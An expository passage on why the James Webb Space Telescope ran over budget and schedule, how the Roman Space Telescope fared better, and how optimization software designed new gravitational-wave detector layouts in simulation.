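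Few people worked on the telescope during its first decade. Bely had another job, monitoring Hubble's engineering, and after 1986 design work continued at a low level. A faster designer could have explored the alternatives sooner, but the mirrors and detectors would still have been missing, and NASA had not yet agreed to pay for them.

### Proving the technology, 2002 to 2008

Illingworth counts ten major technologies that Webb needed but that were not ready for a space mission. They included the lightweight mirror segments, the film for the sunshield, the refrigerator, more sensitive infrared detectors, and a grid of microscopic shutters that lets one instrument study many galaxies at once.

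NASA wanted each technology to reach level 6 on its nine-level readiness scale before it approved construction. At level 6, a prototype has worked in conditions like those of the mission. The project brought all ten technologies to that level by early 2008, five to six years after TRW won the contract. Engineers still had to turn the prototypes into parts that could fly.

In 2010, when the project was in trouble, NASA asked seven experts to review it. The Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (2010) found that the project had spent more than $1.5 billion over more than six years before NASA approved construction. This was an unusually large amount, but the panel thought it was well spent. It cited Hubble as a project that had developed its technology less thoroughly in advance.

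The work also went more slowly than necessary. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA from 2005 to 2009, said Webb had been underfunded during these years. The project's managers planned work for every dollar they received and kept little in reserve. When a prototype had problems, they paid for the extra work by postponing less urgent tasks to a later year. Illingworth calls this "go as you can pay" and says money was particularly short between 2005 and 2008.

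The panel says that deferring work lengthened the phase, but neither it nor Illingworth estimates by how much. The panel also says that the technologies proved harder than expected. If money was the main constraint only from 2005, a full budget would have saved less than three years, because the prototypes would still have needed several rounds of building and testing.

### How the 2008 budget failed

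At a formal review in July 2008, NASA approved Webb with a budget of nearly $5 billion, including operations, and a launch date of June 2014. NASA's managers thought they had a 70% chance of meeting both targets, but the panel concluded two years later that there had been no chance of doing so.

The project's budget repeated the figures in the president's previous budget request instead of adding up the expected cost of each remaining task. It also left out problems that engineers already knew about. NASA's cost analysts had prepared an independent estimate about half a billion dollars higher than the budget NASA approved.

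NASA did add a reserve, but put most of it in the later years:

| Fiscal year | Project's budget (million dollars) | Reserve (million dollars) | Reserve as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 376 | 63 | 17% |
| 2010 | 313 | 116 | 37% |
| 2011 | 191 | 174 | 91% |
| 2012 | 156 | 148 | 95% |
| 2013 | 135 | 125 | 93% |

The high reserve percentages after 2010 are misleading. The project assumed that its costs would fall by about half between 2009 and 2011, but spending normally keeps rising after the preliminary design, as factories start making the final parts. Much of the later "reserve" was therefore money for ordinary work that the budget had left out.

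With so little to spare in 2009, managers kept deferring tasks, which saves money in the current year but makes the whole project more expensive. Suppose engineers put off work on a connector to pay for a mirror repair. The teams that need the connector must wait or work around it while still drawing their salaries. Next year's budget has to cover both the connector and these extra costs, so it runs short too and more work is deferred. According to the panel, deferred work typically costs two to three times as much as it would have if done on time.

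In 2008, for example, the project overspent by almost $70 million and still moved $50 million to $70 million of work into 2009. If the delay doubled or tripled its cost, that work would have cost $100 million to $210 million. These sums are only a rough guide, because the multiplier comes from the experience of managers of such projects and the panel did not measure it on Webb.

The project warned of trouble by rating its own costs "red", the worst grade, in seven of the nine quarterly reports after the 2008 review. NASA's leaders took this to mean that Northrop Grumman was overspending, and they added money a little at a time. But the overruns on the parts that NASA's Goddard center managed itself were about as large in percentage terms.

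The panel attributed the rising cost and delays to "budgeting and program management, not technical performance". Its chair, John Casani, a veteran NASA project manager, repeated the point in a letter to the agency's head. Casani (2010) saw no reason to question the telescope's design or the team's ability to build it.

That verdict applies mainly to the two years after the 2008 review. The panel had little time and chose to concentrate on that period, so it did not examine the earlier technology work in depth. Not all of its members were outsiders, since Illingworth had helped start the project in the 1980s. But the budget figures support the panel's conclusion, because even a perfect design would have missed the 2014 date with that funding.

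### The 2011 rebaseline

The panel estimated that Webb would cost $6.5 billion and could launch in September 2015 at the earliest, which was $1.5 billion more and 15 months later than the 2008 plan. This best case required about $250 million in additional funding in both 2011 and 2012. The panel warned that without that money, the launch would slip to 2016 or later and the total cost would rise by more than the amount withheld.

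The panel had not had time to make a detailed estimate, so it told NASA to make one. NASA did so in 2011, the same year some members of Congress tried to cancel the telescope. The new plan put the cost at $8.8 billion and the launch in October 2018, $2.3 billion more and three years later than the panel's figures. Thirteen months of the extra time were held in reserve. Congress agreed to continue the project but capped development costs at $8 billion. Illingworth told the House that the new schedule would also delay the next large observatory, now called the Roman Space Telescope.

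GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, has reviewed Webb regularly since 2012. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) traces the official changes, which the table combines with the earlier estimates and the panel's:

| Estimate | Total cost | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| Before NASA approved construction | $1 billion to $3.5 billion | 2007 to 2011 |
| First baseline (July 2008 review; GAO dates it to August 2009) | $4.96 billion | June 2014 |
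| Casani panel, October 2010 | $6.5 billion | September 2015 at the earliest |
| Rebaseline, 2011 | $8.84 billion | October 2018 |
| Announcement, September 2017 | No new total | By June 2019 |
| Announcement, March 2018 | No new total | About May 2020 |
| Second rebaseline, June 2018 | $9.66 billion | March 2021 |
| Announcement, July 2020 | $9.66 billion | October 2021 |

More than 80% of Webb's cost increase over the first baseline came in 2011, well before the notorious mistakes of its final years of development. Those mistakes affected the schedule more than the cost. Of the 90 months of launch delay, 38 came after the 2011 rebaseline.

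### Three mistakes during assembly

By 2017 most of the hardware existed, and Northrop Grumman was assembling the spacecraft and sunshield in California. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2018) reported that the project had used up all its remaining schedule reserve, partly because of a problem in a vibration test of the telescope. In April 2018 NASA appointed an independent review board under Tom Young, a retired aerospace executive. NASA (2018) published the board's findings together with its own response. The board described three mistakes in detail:

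- Technicians cleaned valves in the propulsion system with the wrong solvent. Nobody had asked the manufacturer whether it was safe, and the valves leaked. Crews had to take them off the spacecraft, repair or replace them, and put them back.
- A technician misread a step in a procedure and wired a test incorrectly, which sent too much voltage through the transducers that measure pressure in the fuel system. An inspector should have caught this, but took the technician's word that the wiring was right.
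- Fasteners came loose from the covers that protect the folded sunshield. Engineers had worried that the bolts might snag the delicate film, so workers tightened the lock nuts only until they were flush with the ends of the bolts. The nuts could not lock properly in that position. Crews found loose hardware in the spacecraft after a test with intense sound, which imitates a launch.

GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2019) covers the same period, and the full report lists how much time these and other problems took:

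| Date | Problem | Main cause | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Damage to part of a sunshield boom during packing | Execution | 3 weeks |
| April 2017 | Ruined transducers, along with trouble fitting the sunshield | Execution, for the transducers | 1.25 months |
| May 2017 | Leaking valves | Execution | 2 months |
| Fall 2017 | First folding and unfolding of the sunshield slower than planned | Lack of experience | Up to 3 months |
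| October 2017 | Tears in the sunshield | At least partly execution | 2 months |
| April 2018 | Loose fasteners | Design and execution | 5.5 months |

These times cannot simply be added together, because some of the problems overlapped and some used up reserve without moving the launch date.

The solvent and wiring errors were mistakes in execution, since the valves and transducers would have worked if people had handled them correctly. Both errors began with poor written procedures. Clearer instructions might have prevented them, but someone would still have had to follow those instructions and someone else would have had to check the work.

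The fasteners are harder to classify. The board listed them among the human errors, while GAO traced the fault to a design change. The change solved the snagging but created a new problem because engineers overlooked how the nuts lock. A more careful designer could have seen this on paper, but the people who reviewed and carried out the change also missed it. The design of the covers also prevented a realistic test of them on their own, so the fault stayed hidden until they were on the spacecraft, where it took the longest to fix.

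### Why small mistakes took months to fix

The board concluded that even a minor error during Webb's integration and testing could delay the project by months and cost tens of millions of dollars. The repair itself might be simple, but the broken part was usually deep inside an almost finished spacecraft.

To repair the leaking valves, crews removed whole thruster modules and returned them to the manufacturer, which investigated the leaks and refurbished the modules. Before they were all back in place, a technician applied too much voltage to a component in one of them, which added another month of delay. Workers tried to weld replacement transducers into the fuel system, but the first welds were defective and they had to use another kind of joint.

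Earlier in a project, other teams can keep working while one part is repaired. By 2018 most of the telescope's remaining tasks had to be done in sequence, so a delay to nearly any of them would delay the whole project. GAO noted that removing one of the scientific instruments at this point could take about a year.

The sunshield slowed the work even when nothing broke. Unfolding it took a couple of weeks and folding it took nearly two months, according to Space.com's *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope Could Face More Delays and Cost Overruns*. Each rehearsal therefore took more than two months, and engineers did not know how long one would take until they had done the first.

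Between July 2017 and March 2018 the staff completed only about half of the tasks scheduled for those months. They had little opportunity to catch up because about 70% of the planned work already assumed a six- or seven-day week. The board found that long hours had hurt morale and performance, and it recommended hiring more people and giving staff days off.

Better planning could recover some of the time. In spring 2019 a communications amplifier and a processor failed during tests. Northrop Grumman then proposed changes that it expected to save 65 days. Of these, 46 would come from simplifying the vibration tests and rearranging repairs so that crews would open a large panel only once. Such scheduling mostly takes thought, but this plan also depended on the replacement parts arriving on time.

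### What NASA could not test on the ground

Engineers like to test a spacecraft as it will fly, but Webb was too big for a test that unfolded the complete observatory in a vacuum at the temperatures of space. GAO called such a test nearly impossible, and the review board said that the lack of one was the main source of risk after launch.

*The James Webb Space Telescope*, a 2006 description of the mission, already included a plan to test the observatory in stages. Engineers would unfold the full-size sunshield at room temperature and use a smaller model to study how it behaved in the cold. The model they eventually tested was one-third of full size. They tested individual components in simulated space conditions and used calculations to connect the results.

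In 2017, engineers tested the mirrors and instruments together at low temperature in a large vacuum chamber in Houston. They still could not check some of the telescope's most important requirements directly, so they verified those by analysis. But the cold test exposed faults in workmanship, which are hard to find by calculation because engineers normally model the hardware as if it had been built exactly to the drawings.

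More testing was not always worth the time. In 2010 another group of experts found that the project could cut the Houston test from 167 days to 90 and testing at Goddard from 14 months to 10. NASA would know a little less about how the telescope would perform, but the group expected no loss to the science. The Casani panel agreed, partly because a shorter plan would leave time for a second cold test if the first went badly.

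NASA also used calculation in place of a change to the hardware. Engineers worried that air trapped in the folded sunshield would strain it when the rocket's nose cone opened. The rocket's builders improved the vents, but on a flight in August 2020 these reduced the pressure by only about half as much as intended. NASA then repeated its analysis with better data and found that the sunshield was stronger than the first, cautious estimate had suggested. Patches on one of its layers were enough to protect it.

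The missing test was especially worrying because so many parts had to work. Webb had more than 300 single points of failure, parts with no backup whose failure could end or cripple the mission. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the same calculation as for the LHC's joints would give a 26% chance of at least one failure. Reducing that to 5% would require a failure rate of about 1 in 6,000 per part. The 1 in 1,000 rate is only an illustration, but it shows why engineers spent months on nuts, cables and release mechanisms. About 180 of the release mechanisms were small actuators, and the failure of any one could have ended the scientific mission. When the backup circuit in one of them failed a test in 2019, engineers redesigned the device.

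### The cost of keeping the workforce

GAO found that the launch delays after 2017 raised the total cost primarily because Northrop Grumman had to keep its workforce longer. By 2018 suppliers had delivered almost all the hardware, and most of the remaining cost was the salaries of the people assembling and testing it.

The company could not let these people go during a repair and rehire them afterward, because it needed specialists on hand in case a later test revealed a problem with the part they knew. For several years it had forecast that its Webb staff would soon shrink, but new problems kept them on the project. In September 2017 about 500 of its employees were working on Webb, nearly five times as many as it had originally projected.

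The review board used spending over the previous seven months to estimate the cost of the delay. The project was spending an average of $34.7 million a month, and the launch was moving by 29 months:

29 × $34.7 million ≈ $1 billion

NASA's new budget added $828 million, somewhat less than this. At the same monthly rate, the five and a half months for the fasteners would cost about $190 million, far more than the nuts and bolts themselves, although crews used some of that time for other work on the telescope.

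A delay does not always raise the official total cost. When NASA postponed the launch by another seven months in 2020, it kept the $9.7 billion budget because it had enough money in reserve to pay the staff. It had also saved money because the pandemic reduced travel and Northrop Grumman had not earned all of its performance fee.

### Launch and final cost

In October 2019 NASA calculated that it had only a 12% chance of launching the telescope by March 2021. A 70% chance, the usual standard, would have required a date of July 2021. NASA did not change the date until July 2020, when it chose October 2021. By then the pandemic had also slowed work. The new date then came into doubt because there had been unexpected movements when the nose cone separated on two earlier flights of the Ariane 5, the European rocket that would launch the telescope.

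Webb finally launched from French Guiana on Christmas Day. Over the next two weeks it unfolded its sunshield and mirror, and Bely and colleagues report that the sunshield deployed flawlessly. Operators then waited for the telescope to cool, aligned the mirror segments and checked the instruments. Gardner and colleagues write that the telescope works perfectly and its images are much better than expected.

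Webb's commissioning took about six months, as planned, compared with about five years for the first LIGO detectors. LIGO's staff could repeatedly run and adjust their detectors, but Webb's engineers had to find nearly all the faults before launch, and integration and testing took them about 10 years.

NASA's last estimate before launch put the total at $9.7 billion, with about $8.8 billion for development and the rest for the first five years of operation. The total excludes the rocket, which the European Space Agency supplied, and other European and Canadian contributions. For comparison, the Casani panel put Hubble's cost up to launch at $4.7 billion in 2010 dollars, or $5.8 billion including the 1993 repair.

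## The Roman Space Telescope: a flagship that began with existing mirrors

NASA launched the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope (Roman) on August 30, 2026, two months before the first launch date it had committed to. Webb had launched seven and a half years late. NASA's Goddard center managed both telescopes, and astronomers had ranked each first among proposed large space missions. Roman had a head start because NASA built it around an existing telescope. The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds American spy satellites, had given NASA two surplus telescopes with 2.4-meter main mirrors in 2012.

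Roman's mirror is the same size as Hubble's, but its camera sees 200 times as much sky at once as Hubble's infrared camera. Astronomers will use it to search for planets around other stars and to measure about a billion galaxies, which should help explain why the expansion of the universe is accelerating. A second instrument, the coronagraph, blocks a star's light so that much fainter planets beside it become visible. JPL, a NASA laboratory in California, developed the coronagraph to demonstrate the technology.

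### The schedule

Once a decade, a committee of American astronomers recommends which projects the government should fund. In 2010 its first choice for a large space mission was the Wide-Field Infrared Survey Telescope, Roman's original name. The committee based the telescope on the design of an earlier proposed mission, so a workable concept already existed. The first images are planned for December 7, 2026, a little over 16 years after the recommendation (Jspace News, *Roman telescope's first images set for December 7*, 2026).

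More than five of those years passed before the project formally began. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Zurbuchen Directs Goddard To Downscope WFIRST*, astronomers had first expected a launch in 2020, but Webb's overruns consumed money meant for Roman. Later phases went much faster than Webb's. Russell (2021), in *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes*, gave Congress GAO's dates and costs for both projects, and JPL's *NASA’s Dark Universe-Seeking Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope Launches* (2026) adds Roman's launch:

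| | Webb | Roman |
|---|---|---|
| Formal start | March 1999 | February 2016 |
| First official cost and launch date | August 2009 | February 2020 |
| Launch | December 2021 | August 2026 |
| Formal start to official commitment | 10 years 5 months | 4 years |
| Commitment to launch | 12 years 4 months | 6 years 6 months |
| Launch compared with first commitment | 90 months late | 2 months early |
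| Growth in estimated cost since first commitment | 95% | 10% |

Roman passed its critical design review, the last major design check before full-scale fabrication, in September 2021. NASA planned to begin final assembly and testing in January 2025. In August 2025, engineers tested the telescope, instruments and spacecraft together in a cold vacuum chamber, and later that year they added the outer barrel and solar panels. They finished testing the complete observatory in April 2026, and NASA shipped it to Florida in June, about a year and a half after the planned start of final assembly. NASA (2026) reported on October 22 that engineers had finished checking the observatory in space and had begun the last stage of commissioning.

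### What the existing mirrors saved

NASA inherited the main mirror, the smaller secondary mirror and most of the structure that holds them. The raw glass for a large mirror normally has a long lead time, but the National Research Council's *WFIRST in the Programmatic Context* (2014) points out that the mirror was not on the mission's critical path, meaning that other work determined the launch date. Having the mirror early did let engineers start assembling some components sooner.

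The gift mainly made Roman a better telescope. *Wide-Field Infrared Survey Telescope (WFIRST)*, by Smith, Bartusek and colleagues, compares Roman with designs from around 2010, whose mirrors were 1.3 to 1.5 meters across. Roman's larger mirror collects about three times as much light and shows details half the size. It also made room for the coronagraph.

The gift of the mirrors did not make the mission cheaper. An outside firm estimated that the mission would cost $1.8 billion with a 1.3-meter mirror and $2.1 billion with the 2.4-meter mirror, even without the coronagraph. Building a 2.4-meter telescope from scratch would presumably have cost more still. But NASA might never have chosen one that large without the gift, since astronomers had ranked the mission first partly because of its moderate cost.

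### The work of reusing a telescope

To establish what they had inherited, engineers first went through about 11,000 items, including drawings, parts lists and reports of defects and failures, and tested materials for strength and corrosion. This took more than two years and left six risks to track during construction.

Finding out whether the telescope could work at a lower temperature took more than three years, partly overlapping with that review. Its original builders had designed it for room temperature, about 293 kelvin. A mirror that warm would glow too brightly at the longest wavelengths Roman observes. Warming the mirrors from T₁ to T₂ multiplies their glow at wavelength λ by roughly

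e^[(14,400/λ) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where λ is in micrometers and the temperatures are in kelvin. At 1.9 micrometers, going from 266 to 284 kelvin makes the glow about six times as strong, in line with the figures that Smith and colleagues give. At 266 kelvin it is about equal to the background light from dust in the solar system. NASA settled on about 265 kelvin.

In the summer of 2017, engineers cooled the actual mirror to 260 kelvin and measured its surface. Its shape had changed by an average of 22 nanometers, so the mirror needed repolishing to have the right shape when cold. It also needed a new coating, and the secondary mirror needed regrinding.

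The mirror's fixed size also prevented engineers from saving weight by making the telescope smaller, as they usually can early in a project. The National Research Council warned that the mission would probably need a larger rocket than planned, and it eventually flew on a Falcon Heavy. Roman weighs about 10 tonnes, compared with 6.2 tonnes for Webb, although Roman's mirror is less than half as wide.

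New parts also had to fit around existing hardware. Bartusek, Davis and Vess, in *Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope Observatory Implementation and Challenges*, compare this to a game of Tetris, with gaps of only a few millimeters in places. They write that reusing the telescope "amplified" the expected difficulties. By the time they wrote, the design also called for new struts to hold the secondary mirror.

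In November 2018, L3Harris received the contract to complete the telescope. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) reports that delivery slipped from August 2023 to September 2024, which would be almost six years after the contract, even though the telescope's mirrors were already finished when work began. One faulty part in an electronics box cost only about half a million dollars, but workers had to rebuild and retest all the telescope's circuit boards, which took about eight months. L3Harris also struggled to hire enough experienced staff, and in 2023 NASA complained that the company's priorities were affecting the mission's critical path.

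The camera was new and needed 18 infrared detectors, each with about 17 million pixels, four times as many as each of Webb's. In 2014 it was still unclear how reliably factories could make this type of detector or how well it would withstand radiation in space.

Roman still needed full testing, even though it inherited its mirrors. During the cold test in 2025, one of the 18 detectors could not transmit its data, and microscopic frost formed on the detectors. Engineers fixed the data problem by reprogramming the electronics, and they planned to deal with the frost by heating the detectors from time to time in space.

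### Cost cap, cancellation proposals and pandemic

Roman's good record on cost begins in 2020, after the estimates had risen a long way. In 2010 the outside firm estimated that the original mission would cost $1.6 billion. SpaceNews reported that the cost grew by $550 million between a 2015 estimate and the formal start the next year. This was partly due to a decision to send the telescope as far from Earth as Webb instead of into a closer orbit.

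In 2017 independent reviewers called the project "not executable" without more money or a simpler design, according to *Report Lays Out Potential Changes to WFIRST Space Telescope to Reduce Cost*. The reviewers estimated the cost at $3.93 billion. ExecutiveGov reports that they attributed the added complexity to three decisions, including adopting the 2.4-meter telescope and adding the coronagraph.

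NASA kept both but ordered Goddard to bring the cost back to $3.2 billion, according to slides by Kruk (2018). The project dropped part of the camera, which saved about $50 million. NASA also made the coronagraph a separate project with its own capped budget and a rule that it must "do no harm". This in effect took the least mature instrument off the critical path, so a late or failed coronagraph could not hold up the rest of the observatory.

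These cuts did not bring the cost down to the $3.2 billion target. In February 2020 NASA committed to a cost of $3.93 billion and a launch by October 2026. That cost was almost the same as the reviewers' estimate, although the design was now simpler. For Webb, NASA had approved less than its own analysts estimated.

Meanwhile, the White House had begun trying to cancel Roman. According to Russell, the president's budget request proposed cancellation three years in a row. Congress kept the project going. Space Daily's *NASA’s Roman Space Telescope launched today* (2026) counts a later threat to Roman's funding as the fourth. When much of the government shut down in 2025, an exemption let Roman's testing continue.

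The pandemic began just after the 2020 commitment. In June 2021 NASA added $382 million to the budget, bringing it to $4.32 billion, and moved the deadline to May 2027. Russell attributes the whole change to the pandemic. Managers kept working toward the original date and launched nine months before the new deadline. In its 2026 review of NASA's large projects, shortly before the launch, GAO found Roman still within the revised budget. That budget is about 2.7 times the 2010 estimate, though the increase includes the effects of inflation, a larger telescope and an extra instrument.

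### Why Roman did better than Webb

One explanation is that Roman needed less new technology. Its one-piece mirror works just below the freezing point of water, while Webb needed a folding mirror at about 50 kelvin and a new kind of refrigerator. But Russell reports that only four of Roman's nine critical technologies were ready by the preliminary design review, whereas all of Webb's were. Roman's technologies may still have been easier to finish, which this count doesn't measure.

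Better reserves probably helped more. The contractors for the telescope and for the camera's optics and structure overran by a combined $153 million, excluding changes NASA had requested, and Roman covered this from its reserve. In March 2024 the observatory's reserve was still over 18% of the remaining cost. NASA headquarters held additional money and released $66 million that year. Attempts to cancel Roman made its funding politically uncertain, but its managers had money available when problems arose, whereas Webb's managers had postponed work in such situations.

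Some of this came from experience with Webb. Since 2009 NASA has required large projects to estimate their chance of meeting both their budget and their launch date. Roman also reused Webb's engineering. Its instrument frame is made of the same composite material as Webb's, by the same process, and two of the engineers who described Roman's design had worked on Webb.

Roman was also easier to unfold than Webb. After launch it had to deploy four solar panels, two small sunshades, a cover and an antenna. Webb's sunshield was far larger, and rehearsing its deployment was very slow. Roman's simpler structure shortened the final tests and made it less likely that engineers would have to spend weeks removing hardware to reach a fault.

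Most of these differences favored Roman, so comparing the two telescopes cannot show how much each difference contributed. The differences also affect one another. A simple spacecraft is quicker to repair, which uses less of the reserve, and an ample reserve pays for repairs before other teams have to wait. A folding telescope with ample reserves, or a simple one with Webb's 2008 budget, would be a better test.

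Most of Webb's cost growth came by 2011, years before anyone folded the flight sunshield, so better budgeting probably explains much of the difference in cost between Webb and Roman. Roman's simpler assembly is a more likely reason it avoided delays like those Webb had after 2017. The inherited mirrors probably explain little of the difference in cost or schedule. They spared NASA the risk of failures in making the glass, but they complicated the design, and L3Harris still delivered the telescope late.

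### The Habitable Worlds Observatory

The next flagship after Roman is the Habitable Worlds Observatory, which NASA intends to use to look for signs of life on Earth-like planets. Astronomers recommended a large telescope of this kind in their 2020 survey. They estimated that it would cost $11 billion and envisaged a launch in the 2040s. NASA has not yet committed to a date, since the project entered its earliest study phase only in 2024.

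To avoid repeating Webb's history, the survey recommended spending $3 billion to $5 billion on developing the mission concept and its technology before starting the mission. That is two to three times what had been spent on Webb when NASA approved its construction. Engineers from four NASA centers are working through a series of trial designs to find out which technologies are missing and what each would have to achieve.

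Russell's advice to Congress on future telescopes also covers money, including adequate reserves and regular updates to cost and schedule estimates, because early technology work will not prevent budget problems like Webb's. Under rules from 2019, a project of this size must calculate its chance of meeting its budget and launch date before the preliminary design, before NASA commits to the project, and at the critical design review.

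## Instruments designed by AI so far

People designed all the instruments described so far and used computers mainly for calculation. Software has since begun to propose whole layouts. In the most ambitious case, *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) reports dozens of layouts for gravitational-wave detectors that beat a planned upgrade of LIGO in simulation. Rana Adhikari, a Caltech physicist, had led the team that optimized LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s, and Mario Krenn had written software that designs tabletop experiments with light.

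### Searching for a layout

The usual way to optimize a design, making small changes and keeping those that help, doesn't work for layouts because a mirror is either present or absent. Trying every layout is also impractical, because ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, each with its own distances, reflectivities and laser power to tune.

Krenn and colleagues got around this by simulating one large interferometer with far more parts than any detector needs. It is a square grid of cells, most of which have a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. Light enters from three sides of the grid and reaches a detector on the fourth. A mirror that transmits all the light has no effect, while one that reflects all of it closes off a path. The transmission can take almost any value in between, so the optimizer can add or remove a mirror gradually. Different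 settings turn the grid into LIGO or into a detector that nobody has thought of. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and a five-by-five grid has 463.

The optimizer tries to make a single score as low as possible:

score = average of log S(f) over the chosen frequencies + penalties

The standard simulator Finesse calculates S(f), the detector's strain noise at frequency f. Because of the logarithm, halving the noise at one frequency improves the score as much as halving it at any other. The penalties apply when too much light would pass through a mirror or strike the detector. The search also had fixed limits, such as light paths of at most 4 kilometers and mirrors of at most 200 kilograms.

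The search program, Urania, works like this:

1. It starts with a pool of thousands of grids, many of them with random settings.
2. About 1,000 optimizers run in parallel. Each picks a grid from the pool, usually a good one, changes it slightly at random and then adjusts its settings until the score stops improving.
3. If the result is better than the original, it replaces it in the pool.
4. Other processes remove parts that make no difference to the sensitivity and add the simpler versions to the pool.

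The random changes, and the occasional choice of a weaker grid, help the search escape designs that no small adjustment can improve. Progress came in jumps, with the score hardly moving for a long time and then dropping suddenly when the search found a new technique.

To score each design, Krenn and colleagues calculated its noise at 100 frequencies. With fewer, the search produced detectors that were sensitive only in very narrow ranges around the frequencies being checked, which would give them excellent scores but make them nearly useless for real signals.

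The search used about 1.5 million CPU-hours, or roughly two months on 1,000 processors. Most of that time went to running Finesse, which cannot directly calculate how the noise depends on each setting, so the optimizer has to run it repeatedly with slightly different values. Developing and running the algorithms took longer, roughly two years according to Krenn in the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*.

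### How much better the layouts are

Krenn and colleagues compared the new layouts with Voyager, a proposed LIGO upgrade with cold silicon mirrors. They first retuned more than 50 of Voyager's parameters for each frequency band, so that a new layout could not outperform it just by having better settings.

| Target | Band (Hz) | Layouts that beat retuned Voyager | Largest gain over retuned Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
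|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Very distant black holes | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Neutron stars during and after a merger | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

The usual count is 50 layouts, although these numbers add up to 59. In the lowest band, ordinary retuning seems to have helped more than the new layouts, accounting for a factor of about four, compared with 2.2 for the best layout.

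The table shows the largest gain within each band, and the average gains are smaller. On average, the best supernova detector is 1.6 times as sensitive as retuned Voyager, and the best detector for neutron-star mergers is 4.1 times as sensitive. The number of detectable events grows with the cube of the sensitivity, so the merger detector could detect about 69 (4.1³) times as many mergers as retuned Voyager. A later abstract of *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* gives the largest increase in observable volume as 50 times.

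Adhikari gave a much lower figure for LIGO itself in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. He said LIGO would have been 10 or 15% more sensitive all along if the ideas had been available when it was being built. By the same cube rule, that would have meant a third to a half more detections. The larger gains are for particular frequency bands and were calculated from only the noise from the light and the lasers, which probably explains much of the difference.

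### Working out why the designs work

The first designs were incomprehensible. Adhikari told Quanta that they "looked like alien things" and had no sense of symmetry. The researchers then removed unnecessary parts automatically, typically including most of the lasers, and simplified three of the best designs by hand.

The simplified detector for neutron-star mergers is half as sensitive as the original, which reduces the number of events within reach by a factor of eight. It would detect about nine times as many events as retuned Voyager, compared with about 69 times as many for the original.

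The vast majority of the layouts that Krenn and colleagues examined send light into each arm separately, through one of the arm's own mirrors. This is unusual; LIGO splits a single beam at the corner. The all-purpose design uses two 36-watt lasers for this, whereas Voyager would need one 152-watt laser. The arrangement turned out to resemble one that Ronald Drever, a founder of LIGO, had proposed decades earlier.

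The all-purpose design also sends the signal through an extra 3-kilometer cavity before detecting it. According to Quanta, Adhikari's team needed months to understand why. They concluded that the design probably uses a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

The supernova design seems more original. It contains a short cavity with 10-gram mirrors, light enough for the laser beam to move. Their motion amplifies the signal about 1,000 times while adding little noise. Physicists already knew that light pressure can act on a mirror like a spring, but Krenn and colleagues describe this use of the effect as new.

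Many of the other tricks are still "completely alien" to the researchers, according to the Max Planck Institute. Krenn has had the same trouble with smaller experiments. Krenn and Champion (2026) write in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that it usually takes weeks to understand how a computer-designed experiment works. Krenn's group has written software for tabletop optics that produces designs in a form people can usually understand at once. Klimesch and Krenn argue in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that new tools of this kind will be essential for gravitational-wave detectors. Engineers could build a detector without understanding it, but they would have trouble finding the fault if it performed badly.

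### What the simulation leaves out

*Digital Discovery* names several checks that remain to be done, and Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's laboratory, lists more effects missing from the model. The main gaps are these:

- Control: the mirrors of a real detector drift and tilt, and the systems that correct them add noise of their own. The model includes no noise from alignment control, and nobody has studied in detail whether operators could control the new layouts at all. Tracking down noise took up much of LIGO's commissioning.
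- Scattered light: the model treats it as light that disappears. In a real detector, some of it bounces back into the beam and imitates a signal. Weiss's 1972 list of noise sources had the same gap.
- Ground motion and suspensions: the main search ignored them, although the published collection includes some designs that allow for seismic and thermal noise. These effects matter most at low frequencies, where the all-purpose design has most of its advantage.
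- Instabilities: powerful laser light can make a mirror vibrate more and more strongly.

Krenn and colleagues' simplified designs left out the noise caused by heat in the mirror coatings. When they calculated this noise, it was unacceptably high in designs with short cavities, where the beam covers only a small spot on each mirror. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimeters to 5 meters and optimized the designs again. That helped, but the all-purpose detector would still need better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

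The researchers also checked manufacturing tolerances only after the search. They changed one parameter at a time by 1% or 0.1%, then readjusted everything that operators could adjust in a finished detector, such as laser power. These readjustments compensated for most of the errors, but Adhikari's laboratory says some beam splitters would need reflectivity accurate to within about 0.1%. When the researchers changed all the parameters at once, by about 0.1% or less, the detectors lost sensitivity, though Krenn and colleagues do not consider the loss unreasonable.

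A search could include tolerances from the start, but each design would then need many more simulations. *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025) notes that finding the most robust settings takes thousands of detailed, computationally intensive simulations.

To build the all-purpose design, engineers would also have to keep its two lasers synchronized more precisely than current technology may allow. Krenn and colleagues suggest splitting a single laser beam near the corner instead, which would avoid the problem but change the layout.

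Adhikari's laboratory says that nobody has built any of these detectors and suggests testing the key physics of one at tabletop scale. Most of the layouts would not require new kilometer-long vacuum tubes, so they could in principle fit in LIGO's existing buildings. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* reports that a few could become upgrades to existing observatories if tests succeed.

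### Faster searches

Since 2023 several groups have worked on reducing the computing time the search takes. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate Finesse. The network predicts a design's noise and the light power on each part almost instantly, and can calculate how both depend on every setting. Their program uses the network to find promising designs, checks them with Finesse, and trains the network again on the results.

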